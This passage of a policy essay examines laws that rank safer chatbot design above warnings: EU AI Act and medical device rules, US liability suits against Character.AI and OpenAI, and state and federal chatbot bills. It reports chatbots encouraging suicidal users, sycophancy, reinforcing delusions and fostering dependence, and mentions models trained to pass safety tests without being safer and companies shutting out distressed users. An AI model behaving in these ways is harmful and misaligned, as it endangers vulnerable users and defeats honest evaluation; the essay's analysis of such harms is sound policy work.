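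Anthropic's models did worse in longer conversations than on single messages. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages involving clear risk, but in only 56% of longer conversations. Its successor, Opus 4.5, scored 98.6% and 86%, so the improvement is obvious only in the longer conversations. xAI's test includes some longer conversations, but the company reports one combined figure, so readers can't tell whether Grok 4.6 has the same weakness.

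## Laws that rank safer design above warnings

Every chatbot in the 2026 test had at least one built-in guard, yet some still encouraged simulated users who were planning suicide. A law that only requires companies to have safeguards may therefore achieve little. European Union laws on high-risk AI and medical devices go further and tell companies which kind of measure to try first, and American law on faulty products follows a similar principle. However, most companion chatbots fall outside the EU rules, and no American court appears to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot's design was defective.

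### Safer design first in EU law

Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop systems the Act classes as high-risk to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" (European Commission, *Article 9*). For risks they can't eliminate, they must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. They must also provide information and, where appropriate, training.

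These are the same three steps that product designers use. The second step covers only the risks that remain after the first, so a company can't start with a warning to save money, even though Article 9 doesn't call the steps an order of priority. If the rule covered the companion app used by the lonely 16-year-old in the earlier example, the company would first have to consider a model that flatters less and doesn't profess love, then a crisis classifier, and then a notice.

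The rule requires companies to reduce risks only until they can judge the remaining risk "acceptable", whereas a stricter draft would have required them to reduce risks as far as possible. The training in the third step is for deployers, the organisations that use a system, and not for people chatting at home.

Article 9 sets stricter rules for testing. Before launch, companies must test a system against metrics and probability thresholds they set in advance. They must also consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. A testing duty like Article 9's would have pushed it to decide beforehand how much sycophancy was too much, if it had recognised sycophancy as a risk.

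The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a similar rule in its first annex and explicitly ranks the steps by priority. Manufacturers must start with safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and then give warnings and train users. They must also reduce risks as far as possible, the standard that the AI Act dropped.

### Which chatbots the EU rules cover

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses for stand-alone systems does not include friendship or romance, so a companion chatbot is not high-risk just because it is a companion. The list covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

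The duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The table shows how the rules now apply to different chatbots. The dates come from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the European Parliament, and the example of toys comes from SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

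| Product | Must the company put safer design first? | From when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companion or general chatbot | Not unless its intended use is high-risk | No date |
| Chatbot that assesses job applicants | Probably, because employment is on the list | 2 December 2027 |
| Toy with a built-in chatbot | Possibly, if the AI counts as a safety component | 2 August 2028 |
| Therapy chatbot that counts as a medical device | Yes | Now under the device rules, and from 2 August 2028 under the AI Act |

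Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its maker claims for it. An app marketed as a treatment for depression must therefore put safe design first, while one marketed as a loving partner need not, even if the same lonely person might use either. This gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims. The European Commission has proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, which may simplify the position of therapy apps, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Safer design should still rank above warnings under this proposal, since the device rules already require that order.

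Other parts of the AI Act do apply to companion chatbots. They ban certain manipulative practices and require companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. A company whose chatbot complies with the ban must therefore give users this notice, but it does not have to try to make the product safer first.

### Whether a chatbot can have a defective design

American product-liability law treats an unsafe design and a missing warning as separate faults. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, says that a manufacturer that could reasonably have designed a risk out of a product can't rely instead on a warning that leaves much of that risk in place. A saw sold without a guard can be defective even if it has a sticker warning people to keep their fingers clear. The *Restatement* doesn't bind courts, and states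 differ in how they apply it.

The principle matters for chatbots because companies often rely on notices. *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety* (Subramanian, 2026) reports that when Sewell Setzer III used Character.AI, the screen showed a notice that everything characters said was made up. If a court treats the app as a product, that notice would not by itself defeat a claim about its design. In many states, the family would still have to show that a safer design was reasonably available. The experiments on farewells would help show this, since one companion app they examined never pressured people to stay.

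Courts have usually treated software as a service instead of a product, so it is unclear whether strict product liability (liability without proof of carelessness) covers language models. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, adds that the main issue in negligence claims will probably be causation, which depends heavily on the facts of each case.

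The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, brought in Florida. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and allowed her to pursue Google for its role in developing the app, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025). The judge also rejected, at that stage, Character Technologies' argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbots. The ruling treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations.

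Garcia's side described the decision as a chance to hold companies accountable for "marketing a defective product", as quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit*. The decision let her try to prove this, but the judge had not yet weighed any evidence. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the design was defective or had caused Setzer's death.

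The suits against OpenAI may go further. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They claim defective design and failure to warn, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. If the court accepts the design claim, a better warning would not have been enough.

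In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 such cases to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). One court can now handle their shared questions before trial. The cases concern GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. Allan Brooks, who had come to believe he had discovered new mathematics, brought one of them. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

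At the start of December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that the judge in a related federal case rejected a similar state case as grounds for pausing or dismissing it. That ruling did not decide anything about the product's design.

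State governments have mostly alleged deception rather than defective design. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users and built dependence. Deception may be easier to prove than a design defect because a court doesn't have to call software a product. But a company can partly address a deception claim by promising less, without changing the conversations.

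### What recent laws and bills would require

In the first seven months of 2026, lawmakers in 34 US states proposed around 100 chatbot bills, and 16 became law, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, JCOTS. Several states modelled their bills on California's SB 243, so requirements for disclosures and crisis referrals are common. The JCOTS report rejected a separate policy category for companion chatbots.

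The table compares four approaches: Washington's HB 2225, as Subramanian describes it; JCOTS's policy options; the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), as introduced in April; and the model legislation in *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026). Only HB 2225 is already law.

| | Design | Settings and consent | Notices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HB 2225, from 1 January 2027 | No sexually explicit content or manipulative engagement techniques for minors; guards against self-harm content for everyone | None described | At the start and every three hours; every hour for minors |
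| People-First Chatbot Bill | Monthly risk assessment and mitigation; limits on using personal data to shape replies | Parental consent to use younger users' data | Before the first reply, every hour, and whenever a user asks |
| CHATBOT Act | Most protective settings by default for minors | Family accounts for under-13s; parental consent for teenagers | Labels at intervals that parents can set |
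| Virginia options | Default model with limited sycophancy, no imitation of empathy and no romance; easy exit | Adults can opt in to intimate features; parents can loosen minors' settings | Constant label; break reminder every two hours |

Virginia's options come closest to the hierarchy. Everyone would start with a less hazardous chatbot and keep it unless they were adults who created an account and chose a more intimate one. Some adults would choose it, just as some hospital staff kept using the older needles within their reach, so the benefit would be smaller than if companies withdrew the riskier version.

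HB 2225 gives minors much stronger protection than adults. Companies may not prompt a child to return for companionship, promote isolation or encourage secrecy from trusted adults. These bans remove specific hazards instead of warning about them. Adults get crisis protocols and notices, although pressure to stay also worked on adults in the experiments.

The CHATBOT Act addresses one of the main weaknesses of parental controls, that most parents never switch them on. If a parent consents to a teenager's account but doesn't set up a family account, the company must keep the settings at their most protective level. These settings cover time limits, rewards, notifications, payments, unprompted messages and labels saying that the chatbot is AI. None directly limits flattery or romance, so they mostly reduce exposure without changing the hazard itself. The Senate Commerce Committee has since sent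 the bill to the full Senate with unanimous support. The approved version would also require reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from sharing obscene content with minors or materially assisting suicide, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

Two other bills in Congress sit at opposite ends of the hierarchy. The GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions and require age checks for companion accounts, according to JCOTS. The KIDS Act, which the House has passed, would require companies to tell minors that a chatbot isn't human, give them crisis resources and suggest a break after three hours. Several senators have called the House's package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

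The People-First Chatbot Bill relies less on specifying features. It defines chatbots as products and makes companies liable for any injury their chatbots cause, even if the companies took all reasonable care. A company would have a financial reason to use whatever prevents the most injuries, and a notice that didn't work would be no defence. Injured users would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury. The threat of large payments could lead companies to shut out people who mention distress, including some whom the conversation would have helped.

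### Objections about speech and privacy

A rule about a chatbot's design can easily become a rule about what it says. JCOTS describes an unresolved debate over whether chatbot output counts as speech under the First Amendment, and whether users have a right to receive it. The *Garcia* ruling allows for claims about design, but it came from one trial court and did not settle the question.

A rule that chatbots must let people leave without pressuring them to stay should be relatively easy to defend, because it barely restricts what they can discuss. Virginia's suggested default should be harder to defend, because having a chatbot avoid personal pronouns and imitation of empathy would change a large share of its sentences. Letting adults opt out partly addresses this problem, but it doesn't help a 17-year-old who wants to write fiction with an expressive character.

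Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* objects that adults would have to give up identifying information to prove they are not minors. The bill as introduced expressly rules out any duty to verify ages or collect extra data about age. However, a company could still break the law if it should have known from the circumstances that a user was a minor, so a cautious company might check everybody anyway. A company that checks nobody would miss teenagers who enter a false date of birth. The bill therefore has the same trade-off between privacy and protection as the age checks companies already use.

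The CHATBOT Act also raises a privacy problem within families, because it would give parents with family accounts a full record of their child's conversations. The experts whom Yu and colleagues interviewed did not want parents to see raw transcripts, and some children need protection from a parent. Congress could drop the transcripts and keep the default limits on time and notifications, which don't require this access.

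### Objections about fixing one design

The Reason Foundation also argues that the CHATBOT Act would freeze product design by assuming that one arrangement of accounts and controls suits every service. Mullin (2026) makes a related complaint in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

The bill requires the "most protective" setting by default, but the most protective time limit is presumably zero minutes. A regulator would have to decide on a sensible interpretation, and companies might meanwhile make their teen products nearly useless. The bill requires every company to build the same kinds of controls, though parents can change the defaults by creating a family account.

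A law can rank safer design above warnings without specifying the design. Article 9 sets the order in which companies must consider measures but lets them choose their own. The American standard for cigarette lighters set a required test result and let manufacturers choose the mechanism. A similar standard for chatbots might set a maximum rate of dangerous replies in simulated crises. JCOTS suggests letting companies earn exemptions by demonstrating their safeguards or building in limits, such as a three-hour cap on chats.

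Standards based on results need a result that someone can measure. This is easier for crises, since evaluators can already run hundreds of simulated conversations. There is still no agreed test for dependence, so banning a few features, such as guilt-tripping people who say goodbye, may be more practical than setting a standard for it.

### Published protocols without failure rates

HB 2225 requires companies to publish their protocols on suicide and self-harm and to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. Subramanian calls this a start but criticises the law for not requiring companies to publish their evaluation methods or failure rates.

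The criticism is right, because a count of referrals doesn't show how many people at risk the guard missed or how many referrals were false alarms. In the earlier example of a guard for a million weekly users, the high threshold would produce about 2,200 referrals a week and miss 300 people at risk. The low threshold would produce about 51,400 referrals, nearly all of them false alarms, and miss 15 people.

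Companies can't know exactly how many real crises they miss, but they could report how often their chatbot fails on a fixed set of simulated ones. Subramanian also wants them to publish aggregate figures on where safeguards failed, and to give regulators and qualified independent evaluators more detailed evidence. The evaluators would have to keep some test conversations secret and change them regularly. Otherwise a company could train its model to pass the test without making it safer in other conversations.

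The People-First Chatbot Bill goes further than HB 2225 here. It would require companies to assess risks monthly, using metrics set by the attorney general or another official, and to publish information about their chatbots each month. Monthly testing suits products that change quickly. GPT-5's behaviour in the Princeton tests, for instance, changed greatly between mid-August and early October 2025. But few officials may have the expertise to write the metrics. Virginia has no designated agency with the technical knowledge to put an AI law into effect, according to JCOTS, and attorneys general are often short of resources.

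JCOTS also accepts that there is little population-level evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm. It recommends legislation anyway because some users have suffered extreme harm and voluntary measures have not been enough. It also recommends that the commission review the reported data after a year. The CHATBOT Act similarly provides for a federal study of children's mental health and a report on whether the family settings work, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026).

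Such reviews will be much more useful if lawmakers arrange a comparison in advance. A law could require companies to give a new default to a random half of eligible users a few months before the rest, and to publish what happened to both groups. When a safeguard's benefits are uncertain, this would delay protection for some people but show whether the safeguard was worth requiring for everyone.
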